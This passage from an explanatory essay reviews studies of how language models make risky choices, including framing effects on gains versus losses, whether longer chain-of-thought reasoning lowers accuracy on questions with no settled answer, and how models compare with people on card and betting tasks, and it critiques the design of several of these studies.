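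School problems seldom contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model that uses every number in the text will be right on nearly all of them, much as a person who follows the football cue is right on most German cities. All these models are now long out of date, so the figures show how such a shortcut can look and are not an estimate for current systems.

Wording can also affect a choice that has no right answer. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Kenneth Payne (2025) gave language models a choice between a safe option and two gambles, all worth the same on average. One version of each scenario described the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when they feel they are losing. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option, pooling results from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude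 Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking).

| Story | Safe option, gains | Safe option, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Crisis at sea | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The models followed the prediction in the first three stories, hardly reacted in the fourth and did the opposite in the fifth. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the numbers, without the story, the effect disappeared. He concludes that the models picked up human attitudes to risk from the language people use to describe such situations.

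The largest effect is the least convincing because its two versions describe different problems. In the gains version of the championship story, the match is tied, but in the losses version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The safe option then only stops the opponents from adding half a point to their lead, so the team still loses. A long shot is the sensible choice, and a human coach would probably make it. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but the models may have responded to the game situation rather than the wording. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher would have to describe the same situation in two ways.

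### Whether longer reasoning helps

A language model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Each step adds a consideration, much as a person looks up another cue, so choosing the chain's length is like choosing a heuristic's stopping rule. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reviews earlier evidence for and against such reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that it helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, while Stechly and colleagues found that extra steps made planning worse when the model had no way to check its work.

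*Free Energy Heuristics* explains the difference by how sure a reasoner can be of its own evidence. In its account, a reasoner takes in cues one at a time without knowing how reliable they are overall. Each cue provides information about both the answer and that reliability. The theory treats the first as a benefit and the second as a drawback, because the reasoner commits itself more and more to one view of how far to trust its evidence. Each new cue adds less about the answer than the last, and the reasoner should stop when the drawback outweighs the benefit. The less it knew about reliability at the start, the earlier that point comes. In a simulation with 30 cues, the best stopping point moved from the last cue to the fifth as this initial uncertainty grew.

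If the reasoner takes the cues in order of validity, the procedure resembles take-the-best. The two always make the same choice if the validities meet Katsikopoulos and Martignon's odds condition. But under that condition, using all the cues would also lead to the same choice, so the match with take-the-best doesn't show that stopping early has any benefit.

The case for stopping early depends entirely on penalising the reasoner for what it learns about reliability. *Free Energy Heuristics* concedes that the result would disappear if the reasoner maximised the expected usefulness of its decisions. Someone who only wants to be right has no reason to accept that penalty, since with a correct prior, more evidence doesn't make judgements worse on average. The range in which stopping after exactly one cue is best can also be narrow, covering only 40 of 1,875 settings in the simplest version of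 the theory, with yes/no cues.

#### The test on seven models

Language models are predicted to do worse with longer reasoning on questions whose probabilities nobody can settle. *Free Energy Heuristics* tested this with 31 such questions, for example whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total by 2030, and with 14 control questions in arithmetic and probability. Seven models answered every question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering immediately to reasoning for about 15 steps or without limit, for a total of 7,875 responses.

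On the unsettled questions, the AI models were right 77% of the time when they answered immediately, 67% with up to three reasoning steps and 62% with unlimited reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 12.7 percentage points on these questions and 1.7 points on the control questions. A statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models and between questions estimated the loss on unsettled questions at 17.3 points, with a 95% range from 7.7 to 25.5.

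The results varied by model. The loss was clear in three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The two frontier systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also showed a loss, but the probabilities that it was real were 91% and 88%, so neither result is conclusive. Mistral 7B showed no clear effect, and Phi-3.5, the smallest model, did better with reasoning. When the analysis also allowed the effect of longer reasoning to vary by question, the probability of an overall effect fell to 93.5%, just below the study's preset 95% threshold.

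How much this matters depends on what counted as a right answer. For all 31 unsettled questions it was "cannot be determined", which the models could pick from a list, so a model that always picked it would have scored 100% on them. The study therefore found that models which reason for longer are more willing to commit to an answer. That is a fault if they invent a reason for false confidence, as Mistral 7B, the only model in the pilot run, did on some questions. It may not be a fault on a question about future trade, where a good forecaster would estimate a probability instead of declining to answer. The control questions clearly had definite answers, so they couldn't show whether the models that said "cannot be determined" most often were saying it too often.

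At least one question in the pilot could be settled. It defines an invented type of sequence in which each term a(k + 1) is at most a(k) × (1 + 1/k), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on belongs to it. The terms grow by factors of 3/2, 10/9 and 21/20, which are below the maximums allowed of 2, 3/2 and 4/3. The later terms also stay below their maximums, so "yes" is a better answer than "cannot be determined", which the study took as a sign of understanding.

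The result is decent evidence that asking an ordinary model to think step by step can make it less likely to admit ignorance. It is only weak evidence about the reasoning systems now used for the hardest work, because none of the seven models was trained specifically to reason at length, and models with that training will often have practised deciding when to stop.

Other results from 2025 are mixed. In Payne's stories, extended thinking hardly changed how Claude Sonnet 4 reacted to gains and losses. On a scale where 2 is the largest possible difference in risk taking, the effect was 1.68 with thinking and 1.80 without in the championship story, and 0.56 with thinking and 0.64 without in the border dispute. The size of the effect also had little relation to how often the models calculated expected values. But in a betting task, the two models trained to reason at length earned the highest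 scores.

### Models and people on the same tasks

That betting task comes from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared five language models with 360 people on three well-known psychological tests. The researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. Most of the models still scored higher than the people, so the unfamiliar wording did not hinder them much here.

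In one test, players repeatedly draw cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less at first but earn more. All five language models learned to prefer the good decks and outscored the people. But people drew about equally from the two good decks, which were worth the same, while each model favoured one of them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

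Good scores therefore don't show that a model decides as people do, which matters to anyone who wants to use models in place of human participants. Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict human choices and found that their own small networks, trained on invented problems, predicted them better.

People and neural networks ignore information for different reasons. In Newell and Shanks's experiments, each cue cost a penny, so people saved money by stopping early. A language model takes in the whole question at once, so it saves nothing by ignoring part of it. Instead, it learns to ignore information that made little difference during training. Both end up with a rule that fits most of the cases they have met.

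The betting test shows how a fixed rule can suit one set of payoffs and not another. Players saw ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin, and bet part of their points on the colour of that box. The colour split ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. All the models nearly always picked the more common colour. People did so less reliably when the split was close. People bet about a quarter of their points at 6:4 and much more at 9:1, while Li and colleagues found that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% regardless of the split.

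Staking nearly everything on the more common colour, whatever the odds, earns the most points on average, because each point staked gains 0.2 points at 6:4 and 0.8 at 9:1. But at 6:4 the player loses nearly all their points in four rounds out of ten. If losing a point were twice as bad as winning one is good, each point staked at 6:4 would be worth an average of −0.2 points, and the cautious people would have been right to hold back.
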